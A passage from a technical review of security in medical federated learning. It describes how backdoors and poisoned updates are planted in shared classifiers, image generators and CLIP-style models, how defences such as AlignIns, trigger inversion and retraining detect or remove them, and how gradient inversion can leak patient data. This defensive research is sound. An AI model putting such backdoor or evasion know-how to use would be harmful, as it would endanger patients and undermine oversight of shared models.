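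Tests on clean images miss the backdoor because those images don't contain the trigger, and adding more clean images would not help. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) consider a missed backdoor especially worrying in hospitals, where an unnoticed wrong answer may harm a patient.

The type of trigger determines how much access the attacker needs. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, such as a patch in the corner of the image, from semantic triggers, which are natural features of the image. Somebody has to add an artificial trigger to a patient's image before the classifier analyses it, so the attacker needs access to images at the hospital that uses the model as well as the one that trained it. A semantic trigger requires no further access, because the model gives the wrong answer for any patient whose image happens to have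 the feature.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

A backdoored classifier's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger for which it gives the attacker's chosen answer, normally counting only images whose correct answer is different.

A test set of 1,000 dermatoscopy images might contain 700 of moles, 100 of melanomas and 200 of other conditions. The attacker wants the model to classify melanomas as moles when the trigger is present. A researcher who knows the trigger adds it to copies of the 100 melanoma images, then runs three classifiers on the original 1,000 images and the 100 altered copies.

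| Classifier | Ordinary images correct | Clean accuracy | Melanomas with trigger called "mole" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 880 of 1,000 | 88.0% | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Backdoored | 876 of 1,000 | 87.6% | 96 of 100 | 96% |
| Calls every image "mole" | 700 of 1,000 | 70.0% | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The honest classifier scores 15% because it misclassifies some melanomas as moles with or without the trigger, so the backdoor accounts for 81 points of the 96. The last classifier has the highest attack success rate but no backdoor. Its output does not depend on the image, and its low clean accuracy reveals this. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if clean accuracy has stayed close to normal.

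### Five sites and an image-text classifier

In *Secure yet fragile* (2026), Fime, Samiha and colleagues tested backdoors in a federated vision-language classifier, which picks the short text description that best matches an image from a set of possible answers. They started from CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. Five simulated sites, each with a different dominant class, trained the classifier for 50 rounds. The study used three datasets, one of CT slices of 11 organs, one of bowel tissue slides in nine classes and one of kidney cells in eight. None contained chest X-rays or dermatoscopy images.

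The team compared plain federated averaging with three variants. FedProx penalises a site's model for moving far from the shared one. In FedBN, each site keeps its own version of the layers that standardise the network's internal values. In FedPer, each site keeps its own final classification layer. The table shows clean accuracy without and with poisoning, followed by the attack success rate, at the strongest of three attack settings.

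| Method | Organ CT: accuracy | Attack success | Tissue slides: accuracy | Attack success | Kidney cells: accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 90.1 → 33.2% | 70.8% | 84.7 → 18.7% | 99.93% | 59.0 → 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx | 76.1 → 60.7% | 45.7% | 75.5 → 76.1% | 53.6% | 46.0 → 43.8% | 99.98% |
| FedBN | 72.9 → 44.7% | 47.9% | 72.9 → 41.5% | 61.0% | 41.7 → 41.3% | 99.65% |
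| FedPer | 40.8 → 32.7% | 0% | 75.8 → 83.0% | 11.4% | 46.0 → 32.1% | 100% |

Plain averaging had the highest attack success rates on tissue slides and kidney cells, but it did not produce hidden backdoors. Its accuracy on clean tissue slides fell from 85% to 19%, which any coordinator with a test set would notice. On kidney cells, plain averaging and FedPer both ended with 32.07% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. Both models probably gave every image the same answer, like the classifier that labels every image a mole.

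The hidden backdoors appeared with FedProx and FedBN. On kidney cells, both methods kept clean accuracy within about two points of normal, yet the model gave the attacker's answer for nearly every image with the trigger. On tissue slides, FedProx lost no clean accuracy, and the attack worked on about half of the images. Fime and colleagues credit both methods with partial resistance on some collections, but a backdoor that works half the time and leaves clean accuracy intact is more likely to reach patients than one that ruins the model.

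FedPer's 0% on organ CT is weak evidence of protection, because this classifier was right on only 41% of the images before the attack. A classifier that makes so many mistakes would normally give the attacker's answer by accident now and then, so a rate of exactly zero suggests that it never gave that answer to any image.

Fime and colleagues froze the CLIP image network in all their main experiments, so training changed only the classification layer. Under FedPer, each site kept that layer to itself. If their description of FedPer is complete, the sites exchanged nothing that training had changed, so a backdoor at one site could not spread to the others. FedPer's scores would then reflect how each site's own classifier behaved, and would not show that keeping part of a model local stops a backdoor from spreading.

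Fime and colleagues don't state how many of the five sites were poisoned, or how often the unpoisoned models gave the attacker's answer. With plain averaging, the results were identical at all three attack settings. The backdoor test is one short section of a study mostly about a different threat, small changes to an image that fool a model nobody has tampered with. The researchers tested the two defences only against that threat.

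### Poisoned image generators

A federation can also train a model that produces artificial images, which researchers can share more freely than patients' images and use to enlarge small training sets. Jin and Li (2023), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, tested such a generator on 3,297 skin images from ISIC and 5,856 chest X-rays from a pneumonia collection. They divided each collection equally among four simulated sites, one of them malicious.

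A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other: a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. In Jin and Li's design, each site kept its discriminator and shared only its generator. All the malicious site's real images had the same small patch, so its discriminator could recognise a real image by the patch alone. The site's generator then got no useful feedback about skin or lungs, and averaging the generators spread the damage to the other sites.

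The shared generator produced distorted images. Jin and Li measured how far these were from real images using LPIPS, a score for which lower is better. With a medium-sized patch, the score for benign skin lesions rose from 0.67 to 1.04. Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack because it uses a trigger, but the trigger doesn't bring out a hidden wrong answer, and anyone who looked at the generated images would see the problem.

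Their defence, FedDetect, has each site report its generator's training loss, a measure of how badly the generator is doing. After ten rounds, the server starts looking for outliers among the losses. Each time it flags a site, it multiplies the site's weight by dᶜ, where c is the number of times it has flagged the site and d is 0.9 for the skin images. After ten flags, the site's weight has been multiplied by a total of 0.9⁵⁵, or about 0.003, so the site has practically no influence left.

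FedDetect worked well in this test. Averaged over patch sizes, LPIPS on the skin images was 0.73 with FedDetect, 0.84 when the team retrained the poisoned generator on 500 real images per class, and 1.00 with a robust aggregation rule. On chest X-rays, it was 0.41 with FedDetect and 0.64 with the retrained generator. A skin-lesion classifier trained on 500 real images per class reached 73% accuracy, and adding images from the protected generator raised this to 80%. When the classifier had more than 200 real images per class, adding images from the poisoned generator lowered its accuracy.

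The defence depends on every site sending its true loss, which Jin and Li assume trusted software at the site will compute and report. The honest sites also held random portions of one collection, which made the malicious site easier to spot than it would be among real hospitals.

*Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025) also studies sabotage without a backdoor. It used chest X-rays, tissue slides and HAM10000, and reports that an attack reduced test accuracy by 44.49% while distorting the images only slightly by the paper's own measure.

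### Marks that mislead by accident

Even without an attacker, a classifier can learn to respond to an irrelevant mark, just as it can learn to treat the bedside view of a chest X-ray as a sign of illness. Jin and Li point out that many medical images naturally contain patches that resemble triggers, and give examples from ISIC and a collection of endoscopy images.

Suppose the doctors at one clinic draw an ink ring around any spot they intend to remove, and then photograph it. Most melanomas in the clinic's collection would have a ring and most harmless moles would not, so a network could lower its error by using the ink to predict melanoma. Something similar could happen with the letters that mark left or right on a chest X-ray, if their style differs between hospitals and one hospital treats much sicker patients.

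Unlike a backdoor, such a shortcut raises the model's score on the clinic's own test images, because they also have ink rings. The failure appears only at a hospital that doesn't draw rings or draws them around everything. A backdoor endangers patients whose images contain the trigger, but the shortcut is most dangerous for patients without a ring, because the model may take the missing ring as a sign that a melanoma is harmless.

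Accidental shortcuts are much easier to test for than deliberate backdoors, because staff know which marks their images contain, while only the attacker knows what triggers a backdoor. To test for a shortcut, staff can add a ring to images of moles, or crop it out of images of melanomas, and count how many of the model's answers change. An attack success rate is calculated the same way.

### Comparing the directions of updates

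The rules that filter out crude poisoning mostly look for updates that are far from the others. A site that plants a backdoor also trains on ordinary images, so its update can be similar in size to an honest site's. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, therefore compare the directions of the updates with a method called AlignIns, which gives each update two scores.

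1. The cosine between the update and the current shared model, which shows whether the site is moving the model in roughly the same overall direction as other sites.
2. The share of the update's largest changes (the top 30% of parameters) that have the same sign as the majority of sites' changes to those parameters.

The server then calculates how unusual each site's score x is:

z = (x − median) / σ

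Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. By default, the server discards an update if either of its z values is above 1 or below −1. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median length and averages all the remaining updates.

Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small everyday photographs, with 20 sites, four of them malicious. These are the results when all sites had similar images, averaged over three kinds of backdoor attack:

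| Aggregation rule | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy without attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 61.7% | 97.5% | 89.5% |
| Geometric median | 75.5% | 33.0% | 87.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.6% | 36.2% | 87.0% |
| AlignIns | 2.2% | 0.6% | 88.6% |

AlignIns did about as well as a perfect filter that removed exactly the four malicious sites. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median did worse than no defence and Multi-Krum did only slightly better. Both had limited the damage from corrupt updates in Malkani's audit, so a rule that works against sabotage may still do little against a backdoor.

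The method's new checks, which compare the directions of updates, were not enough when the sites had different mixes of images, as hospitals do. The attack succeeded on 94% of images when the server used only the sign score, 78% with only the cosine, and 47% with both. The success rate fell to 1.7% when the server also shortened long updates, a much older precaution.

The threshold is a problem for small federations. Suppose five honest hospitals have sign scores of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. The median is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so the hospitals at 0.78 and 0.82 have z values of −1.4 and +1.4, and the server discards both. Because σ shrinks as the sites become more alike, the largest z is practically always above 1, and the rule will exclude a site in nearly every round. With 20 similar sites, this reduces accuracy only slightly, but among the six dermatology centres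 the rule could repeatedly exclude the same one, as Multi-Krum did with Queensland. The mathematical guarantee for AlignIns also requires fewer than a third of the sites to be malicious, so it would cover the six centres only if at most one were malicious.

No one seems to have tested AlignIns on hospital images. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that experiments on federated backdoors differ in their settings, contain implementation errors and make unrealistic assumptions, so results from other studies are hard to compare with those for AlignIns.

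### Inspecting the finished model

A coordinator can also examine the shared model instead of the updates. The main technique is trigger inversion, in which a program attempts to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible diagnosis, it searches for a small change that, when applied to almost any image, makes the model give that diagnosis. If one diagnosis is far easier to force than the others, the model may have a backdoor.

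*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies this to image-text models. The inspector needs the complete model, a list of the possible answers and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can be unrelated to the model's task. The inspector does not need an example of the trigger. A federation could meet these requirements without collecting patient images. Every site also has the complete model, so any hospital could run the inspection, even in a federation that hides individual updates from the server. The inspection would not reveal which site planted the backdoor.

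Trigger inversion had its largest test in a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, where it performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The method needs a lot of computing and careful tuning. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger looks like a normal part of the data, as an ink ring on a skin image would. Looking for an outlier among the diagnoses also makes little sense for a classifier with only two answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia.

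Other methods examine the training images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes one for healthcare images, and its medical test used small chest X-rays. The method looks for training images that produce unusual activity inside the network. It requires the full training set, which the coordinating server in federated learning does not have. A hospital could run such a check on its own images to see whether an intruder had altered them, but a malicious hospital would have no reason to report the result.

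### Retraining on clean images

If a model may have a backdoor, a hospital or the coordinator can retrain it briefly on images known to be clean, so that it gradually stops responding to the trigger. Fenaux and colleagues argue that this works only on weak backdoors, which changed the model little. Removing a strong one takes so much retraining that the model also loses accuracy on ordinary images. Filters, by contrast, miss weak backdoors because they let small deviations through.

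Fenaux and colleagues tested 13 existing defences against an attacker who knew the defence and saw every honest site's update before sending its own. The attacker defeated all of them by controlling at most four of 20 sites, and needed only one site for some. The researchers then combined filtering with retraining, and three versions of the combination withstood every attack they tried. Real attackers would seldom know so much, so the success of these three versions is more convincing, and the earlier failures are less alarming than they would otherwise be. Standard retraining often destroyed the federated model, so the researchers had to limit the size of each retraining step.

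The clean images are harder to find in medicine. Fenaux and colleagues use between 1% and 4% of the total training data, which could come from a trusted participant, a public collection or patients who agree to share their images. The six dermatology centres have 18,597 training images, so 4% is 744. Some diagnoses make up less than 1% of the collection, so a representative sample of 744 would contain at most seven images of each. Retraining on so few could easily make the model worse at recognising those diseases.

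Khan and colleagues report encouraging results from a defense tested on chest X-rays and tissue slides, though without federated training. They studied image-text models that a hospital adapts by training only a prompt, a short list of numbers that the model reads together with the name of each diagnosis. An earlier attack on such prompts had succeeded on more than 90% of images with the trigger. Khan and colleagues trained a new prompt on a small clean dataset while pushing it away from the infected one. This lowered attack success more consistently than blurring or compressing the images, and largely preserved accuracy on clean images. They also found that an infected prompt could carry its backdoor into a different medical model, though success varied with the models and the images.

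In Jin and Li's experiment, by contrast, retraining did not repair the poisoned generator, even with 500 real images per class. The attack had changed the generator drastically, so this result is consistent with Fenaux and colleagues' account, although generators may also respond to retraining differently from classifiers.

A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' images can't directly measure whether this removed the backdoor. Researchers can calculate the attack success rate before and after retraining because they chose the trigger. The hospital can measure only accuracy on clean images, which may have been normal even before retraining.

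## How likely a poisoned hospital update is outside the laboratory

Backdoor experiments assume that an attacker already controls a site, so they can't show how often that would happen. Two studies give opposite impressions of the danger. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated published attacks under more realistic conditions and concluded that the usual tests overstate the risk. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that one compromised institution could make a shared model misdiagnose patients at every participating hospital, and that finding the source could take more than a year.

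Neither study estimates how likely an attack is. Chen and colleagues studied large populations of phones and similar devices, and much of their reassurance doesn't apply to a network of only a few hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues write about hospitals, but they present a reasoned scenario rather than an experiment.

### Published attacks under harder conditions

Attack experiments often give the attacker advantages that a real attacker would lack. According to Chen and colleagues, in many experiments the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the sites, or the corrupt sites take part in every round. In some, the attacker can read the honest sites' updates before sending its own. In others, the attacker multiplies the corrupt update so that it outweighs the rest. Chen and colleagues found that this can noticeably lower the model's accuracy on ordinary data and so expose the attack.

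Chen and colleagues removed these advantages in a simulation with 100 sites, 10 of which the server drew at random for each round. At most 10% of the sites were malicious, and they could see only one another's past updates. The sites had different mixes of labels. Some had slow computers and trained less, and some lost their connection before the server received their updates. Chen and colleagues used federated averaging without any defence because they consider this typical of real systems.

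Most studies report the attack success rate after the final round, but the rate can vary widely between rounds. Chen and colleagues instead averaged it over the last tenth of the rounds and reported its spread, along with the model's accuracy on ordinary data.

Several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the six datasets under idealised conditions, but under the practical conditions the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, three attacks had much lower success rates at every share of malicious sites, while a fourth, EdgeCase, remained effective. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at a particular share of malicious sites, but accuracy on ordinary data collapsed there too. Adding malicious sites did not always make an attack stronger.

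The results for images are less reassuring, because several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday photographs, as well as on two text datasets. The rates on CIFAR-10 could vary considerably between rounds. The clearest evidence that idealised tests exaggerate the risk therefore comes from tabular data, which has little in common with X-rays or skin images. None of the six datasets contained medical images.

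An unstable backdoor can still harm patients. A hospital federation may stop training after a fixed number of rounds and use the final model for months or years. If the backdoor is strong in the last round, it stays strong for as long as the hospitals use that model. Hospitals can't rule this out, even though an attacker can't rely on it.

Chen and colleagues also implemented attacks meant to ruin the model's general accuracy, but left out the results because they were incomplete. Their evidence therefore supports conclusions about backdoors but not about this kind of sabotage, which was the main subject of Malkani's audit.

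### Why random selection does not protect hospitals

Chen and colleagues give an example of how random selection limits an attacker. The server draws 10 of 100 sites per round, and an attack needs at least four corrupt sites among the ten. To have that many in 99% of rounds, the attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 sites. The exact number is 69 if the server never draws the same site twice in one round. An attacker who controlled 10 sites would have four present in fewer than 1% of rounds.

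An attack can also last several rounds. If a single corrupt site has a 10% chance of selection in each round, its chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Neither calculation applies well to a hospital federation, where all the hospitals normally take part in every round. A corrupt hospital is then present every time, and its chance of taking part in five rounds in a row is 100%. The table compares the conditions, assuming six hospitals with equal weights.

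| | Many attack experiments | Chen and colleagues | Six equal hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sites the attacker controls | 20–50% | 1–10% | 17% for one hospital |
| Rounds in which a corrupt site takes part | All, or those the attacker chooses | 10%, at random | All |
| What the attacker knows of other sites' updates | Sometimes every honest update | Past updates from other corrupt sites | The other hospitals' combined contribution in past rounds |

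On the first two points, a small hospital federation is closer to the idealised experiments than to the practical ones. The range of 1% to 10% makes sense for phones, because breaking into thousands of devices is hard. In a federation of fewer than ten hospitals, a single compromised site is already more than 10% of the participants.

Random selection also does less than the examples suggest. If the server draws K of N equal sites, each site has a K/N chance of selection and a weight of 1/K when selected. Its average influence on the shared model is therefore

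(K / N) · (1 / K) = 1 / N

If 10 of 100 equal sites are selected for each round, a corrupt site has a weight of 10% in a tenth of the rounds. That averages 1%, the same as if all 100 sites took part every time, because the total number of sites determines the average. However, a lone corrupt site takes part in only about one round in ten, and honest training in the other nine may weaken a backdoor. In a federation of six equal hospitals that all take part in every round, a corrupt site has a weight of 17% each time.

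Deadlines for sending updates may also protect hospitals less. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who waits for the honest updates before computing its own risks missing the server's deadline. But in RACOON, a failure at one hospital could leave the other hospitals' machines idle, which suggests the others had to wait for a late site.

Some of the findings could still apply to hospitals. The listed settings for the idealised and practical tests differ only in heterogeneity, meaning how much participants vary in their labels, computing power and connection quality. If random selection was the same in both tests, it can't explain the gap between their results. Hospitals differ in their patients and labels, which might also weaken some backdoors. But the experiment changed all three kinds of heterogeneity together, so it doesn't show whether the labels mattered.

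### One compromised institution among 20 to 50

Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies to construct eight scenarios for attacks on medical AI. In one, 20 to 50 institutions jointly train a pathology classifier through federated learning. An attacker takes over one institution's computer and sends poisoned updates. The server's robust aggregation rule fails to stop them, and the shared model starts to misclassify rare cancers at every hospital. Because privacy rules limit what anyone can inspect, the other hospitals can't easily tell where the errors came from.

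Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections and base none of them on a documented incident. They estimate from expert judgement, not measurement, that detection would take more than a year. They give the scenario medium confidence, which they define as support from similar studies in related fields.

The most important premise is that an attacker needs only 100 to 500 poisoned examples, however large the training set is. Abtahi and colleagues attribute this to how many times the model is trained on each example. If training passes through the data three to five times, 250 poisoned examples expose the model to the backdoor 750 to 1,250 times, whether there are 10,000 other examples or a million.

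Federated averaging complicates this argument because the server multiplies the poisoned site's update by the site's weight. In a federation of 50 equal sites, only a fiftieth of the change reaches the shared model in each round. The attack could still succeed over many rounds. Abtahi and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single malicious site with 250 poisoned examples succeeded at least 60% of the time, but the simulation used a language model. Their figures for medical image classifiers come from networks trained in one place, mostly on everyday photographs.

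A few hundred poisoned images are also easier to notice at one hospital than in the whole federation. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 250 poisoned images at one of 50 institutions, each of which contributes 20,000 clean ones. The poisoned images make up 0.025% of the total but about 1.2% of that hospital's collection. A second doctor who checked 100 of the hospital's images at random would have a 71% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, but might take a single wrong label for an honest mistake. The attack would be much easier to notice at a small clinic, since the smallest of the six dermatology centres has only 351 training images.

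The premise that robust aggregation would fail is plausible for backdoors, which got past the geometric median and Multi-Krum in tests by Xu and colleagues. It is less convincing for cruder attacks, because several equally weighted aggregation rules in Malkani's audit prevented much of the damage from one bad centre. Abtahi and colleagues themselves recommend robust aggregation as the primary defence against this scenario. One of the two attack studies they cite for the scenario introduced an attack that Chen and colleagues also implemented, but they left out its results, among others.

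The scenario is more credible because the cancer is rare. Honest hospitals can offset wrong labels only if they have enough correctly labelled cases of their own, and with a rare disease they may have almost none. Lower accuracy on this cancer would also barely change the model's average score.

Combining the shared model with a local one, as in some RACOON tests, would protect a hospital only if it had enough cases of the rare cancer to train its own model to recognise the disease. A small hospital might not have enough.

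### A short list of suspects

Tracing the source may be easier than Abtahi and colleagues suggest. They argue that it would require forensic analysis of the model's parameters, which current medical federations don't perform. But a coordinator with 20 to 50 known sites could retrain the model without each site in turn and see when the errors disappeared, much as Malkani did with leave-out controls. This would be impossible with millions of phones. Even with a few dozen sites, it would take a lot of computing, and it would work only after someone had noticed the errors and collected enough affected images to test each version.

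The scenario is also inconsistent about how many hospitals are compromised. The main description has one, but a later passage has attackers make small changes at several so that no single site looks unusual. A coordinated attack would be much harder to trace by leaving out one site at a time, but the attacker would have to break into several hospitals.

Hospitals in a federation usually know one another and sign contracts before they exchange updates. This makes it harder for an outsider to join under a false name than in a federation of phones, and the coordinator can ask a suspect hospital to inspect its images. A hospital's managers also have little reason to sabotage a model that their own doctors use. But contracts don't deter an intruder who has broken into a hospital's network, and whose updates would appear to come from a trusted partner.

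### Insiders

Abtahi and colleagues consider the most feasible source of poisoned data to be staff with routine access, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. These staff can add images or change labels during their normal work, without breaking into any system. Possible motives include harming a particular group of patients, weakening a rival health system and financial gain.

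In the paper's general threat model, these insiders can't reach the model's code or the training computers, so they could poison data but not alter an update directly. The attacker in the federated scenario needs more access, because that attack changes updates during training. An administrator of the hospital's training computer could do it, but far fewer people have that job than have permission to edit labels.

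The paper gives no figures for how often hospital staff tamper with data, and the number of people with access is weak evidence of how many would do so.

### Hacked hospital computers

Criminals break into hospital computer systems. In a survey cited by Kelly and colleagues, 81% of 223 organisations had experienced cyberattacks, and attackers compromised the data of more than 110 million US patients in 2015. Breaches reported to the US health department rose steadily from 2009 to 2020. These figures are old and mostly count stolen data and disrupted systems, so they are evidence that intruders can get in but not that they change diagnostic labels.

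The outdated software that Kelly and colleagues warn about includes Windows 7, for which Microsoft no longer supplies routine security fixes. Some hospitals also have "flat" networks, in which any device can communicate with almost any other, so an intruder who takes over an office computer may be able to reach the one that trains the model. Dividing the network into segments makes this harder.

In 2019 researchers demonstrated malware that could add or remove signs of disease in three-dimensional scans. Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack of this kind. An intruder who wants money can get it by locking a hospital's computers, and would wait much longer for any profit from a poisoned classifier. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants to cause harm without attracting attention, and such people are probably much rarer than extortionists.

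A federation is also exposed to its least secure member. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists uneven compliance with security protocols among the reasons why a coordinator can't guarantee that every site behaves well. If each of N hospitals has the same independent chance p of a break-in within a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose, for illustration, that p, the chance of a break-in at any one hospital, is 2%. The chance of at least one break-in is then 11% for six hospitals and 64% for 50. But with equal weights, a compromised site supplies only 2% of the shared update in the larger federation, compared with 17% in the smaller one. For ordinary sabotage, the two effects roughly cancel out on average. For a backdoor they may not, because even a site with a small weight can implant one if the other hospitals' updates don't counteract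 it.

### Flaws in the federated learning software

An attacker may also exploit the software that connects the hospitals. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced fixes for three flaws in FLARE, a federated learning toolkit popular in medical research. The most serious was in the dashboard's system for managing users. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. An attacker on the network might have been able to tamper with data or run programs without a password or any mistake by a user. All versions before 2.7.2 were affected.

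Such a flaw could make the defences discussed so far irrelevant. Robust aggregation protects the shared model from bad sites but assumes that the server can be trusted. An intruder who controlled the server could change the shared model after the updates had been combined, or switch off the filter. Every hospital would receive the altered model in the next round.

Another of the three flaws was in how FLARE decodes messages. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186*, an attacker who sent a malicious message might be able to run code on the receiving computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2022-257* (2022) describes a similar flaw in FLARE versions before 2.1.4, where a network attacker without special privileges might run programs by sending messages.

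These records show no sign that anyone used the flaws against a hospital. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's assessment of the dashboard flaw, added to its entry on 29 April 2026, listed exploitation as "none". That was only a day after publication, so the assessment doesn't cover what happened at hospitals that installed the update late. Hospitals could be slow to update, particularly if their networks are as restricted as some of those in RACOON. The severity score measures how easy and how damaging an attack would be, not how likely it is.

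The software-security company Meterian lists no known vulnerabilities in version 1.29.0 of Flower, another widely used toolkit. This is only weak evidence that Flower is safer than FLARE, because vulnerability databases include only flaws that somebody has found and reported.

### Which platforms include robust rules

Chen and colleagues compared 14 platforms for federated learning and simulation. All of them offer federated averaging, but only three list a robust rule: IBM's platform has Krum, Flower has Krum and Bulyan, and Alibaba's FederatedScope has both and others. The comparison doesn't cover default settings, so it gives no evidence that any platform uses a robust rule unless the operator selects one. It also leaves out NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL, which Intel originally developed.

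Malkani's audit showed that Krum and Bulyan are poorly suited to small hospital networks. A coordinator who picked either rule could easily end up with a worse classifier and little protection.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of robust rules to their complexity, computing demands and need for extra infrastructure. For hospitals, the accuracy these rules lose when there is no attack may be an equally good reason to keep averaging as the default. Chen and colleagues advise operators to test attacks under their own conditions before adopting an elaborate defence, and to watch for unexplained drops or swings in accuracy during training. In a small federation, those tests should include the corrupt hospital in every training round.

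### Mistakes and missing incidents

Accidental faults, which can occur without an intruder or a motive, seem to account for the bad data found in the glioblastoma federation and in RACOON. Low scores at particular sites revealed those faults, but a careful attacker would try to keep the scores normal.

The evidence gathered by Abtahi and colleagues includes no documented attack, which is only modest reassurance. Attacks may be rare, but a successful backdoor could go undetected. There have also been few targets, because most medical studies of federated learning only simulate it, and an attacker has little reason to poison a model that never reaches patients.

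## Keeping updates secret while checking them for tampering

The server has to examine each hospital's update separately to find out which hospital sent a bad one. But each update contains information about the patients whose images produced it, so some federations use cryptography that lets the server see only the sum of all the updates. Most filters for bad updates then stop working, because they compare one hospital's update with another's.

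Researchers have proposed several ways to keep updates secret while protecting the shared model. The one that needs the least computation limits how far a single hospital can push the model in each round, whether or not its update has been tampered with. Others check updates more thoroughly, but they either need a lot of computation or require the hospitals to trust a chip maker instead of the coordinator.

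### How an update can reveal a patient

An update can reveal the image a model was trained on. Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. After one training step on a single image, the change in each weight equals the brightness of its pixel times the change in the constant. If the constant changes by 0.5 and the first three weights by 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20, dividing each weight's change by 0.5 gives pixel brightnesses of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4.

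When a step uses two images, their changes add up. Suppose the second image has pixels of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8 and changes the constant by −0.3. The constant then changes by 0.2 and the weights by −0.08, +0.42 and −0.04. Dividing the weight changes by the constant's change now gives −0.4, 2.1 and −0.2, which matches neither image. This is roughly why an update based on many images is safer than one based on a single image.

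Simple division doesn't work in a deep network, so an attacker has to search for an image that would have produced a similar update. Researchers call this gradient inversion.

An update can also reveal that a patient's data were used in training, even if nobody can reconstruct the image. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* (Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues, 2023) describes this as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data were in a collection. If the collection contains only melanoma patients, knowing that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

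### Attempts to reconstruct chest X-rays

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues reported the most detailed test on chest X-rays. They criticised earlier experiments on medical images for holding the network's normalisation statistics fixed during training. One of these was by Kaissis and colleagues (2021), whose research included a classifier for children's chest X-rays. Normalisation statistics are running averages that keep the network's internal values on a standard scale, and they normally change with every training batch. The older attack failed when the statistics changed, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues built a new one that accounted for this.

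One simulation included eight hospitals with between 8 and 512 X-rays each, from healthy people and COVID-19 patients, and a ninth site with only one X-ray. The attacker had each site's update, the current shared model and the normalisation statistics, and used an average chest X-ray from another collection as a starting point. The attack recovered a recognisable copy of the ninth site's X-ray. For the other eight sites, it produced pictures that sometimes looked like chest X-rays but matched none of the training images.

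Even the hospitals with eight X-rays were safe from this attack, and the smallest of the six dermatology centres has 351 images. But the reconstructions became clearer in later rounds and when the network was pretrained, as medical classifiers usually are. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also did not test attacks that use generative models, which can fill in missing detail with plausible anatomy.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with newer networks and everyday photographs. They first strengthened the attack so that its failures would be stronger evidence. They judge reconstruction improbable in modern systems, even when a site trains on one image at a time, as long as the server follows the agreed procedure. Both reassuring studies come largely from companies with an interest in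 the result. Hatamizadeh and colleagues all worked at NVIDIA, which makes FLARE, and most of Valadi's team work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software.

Valadi and colleagues do not consider servers that alter the model to make it leak more. They also leave out attackers who have a generative model trained on similar images, arguing that the server in a privacy-sensitive federation may not have such knowledge. This argument is weak for chest X-rays, because anyone can train a generator on the large public collections. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that generative models have further improved reconstructions, and that attacks now extend to large batches and to information collected over several rounds.

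Newer medical results are mixed. In *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models*, an attack on an ordinary federated network recovered coarse structures and some features resembling the training images. Text may leak more than images. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) found that attacks on three language models recovered between 9.4% and 18.1% of the clinical terms in patients' reports. The journal version describes this as a worst case, in which a malicious server can modify the model.

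Uncertainty about the risk can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the exchanged models might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the providers did not extend the pilot.

### A federation that translates brain scans

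The most recent medical test found little danger of reconstruction but a serious membership leak. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns an MRI scan of the head into an artificial CT scan, which radiotherapy planners can use to calculate doses without exposing the patient to another CT. The data came from 102 patients at five centres. Four centres trained the model together for 20 rounds, and the fifth, with 23 patients, was used only for testing.

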